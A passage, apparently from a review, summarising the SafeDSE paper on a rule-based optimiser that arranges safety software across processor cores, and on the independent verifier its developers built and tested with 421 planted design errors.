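A search can also go wrong when it uses exact rules and no learned model. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a tool that arranges safety software on a computer with several processor cores. It decides, for example, which functions need a separate checking program and which core runs each program. A checker that shares a core with the program it checks can't be relied on to catch a hardware fault in that core. The tool finds the cheapest arrangement that meets every rule and can prove that nothing cheaper does. It then writes part of a safety case.

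Its developers found that mistakes in the rules nearly always produced plausible results instead of error messages. In one case, a missing pair of parentheses stopped a rule from restricting the value it was supposed to set. In another, an omitted link in the timing rules let the tool report that two cores could run many tasks at full speed. A third mistake made communication between cores appear to take no time.

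An optimiser makes this kind of mistake more dangerous. If a missing rule makes some unsafe designs look cheaper than the safe ones, a search for the cheapest design will tend to choose an unsafe one. The same selection effect occurs with a surrogate, but here it comes from one wrong line in the rules rather than a small rate of random error.

The developers therefore wrote an independent verifier that shares no code with the optimiser. To test it, they planted 421 errors of 15 kinds, such as a switched-off safety component, in correct designs. The first version caught only 191. The tool then wrote safety arguments for all 230 faulty designs that the verifier missed.

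The first verifier failed because it took some values, including running times and the order of tasks, from the design it was checking. The developers rewrote it to calculate these values itself. The new version caught all 421 planted errors and still accepted all 4,113 verified designs from their experiments. However, they had improved it after seeing which errors it missed, so the perfect score shows that it catches those 15 kinds of error but is much weaker evidence that it catches other kinds.

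The verifier also covers only part of the safety case. Its checks supported between 49% and 62% of the lowest-level claims in the three arguments the researchers examined. Engineers have to find other support for the remaining claims, including the claim that a checking program detects the faults it is meant to catch.
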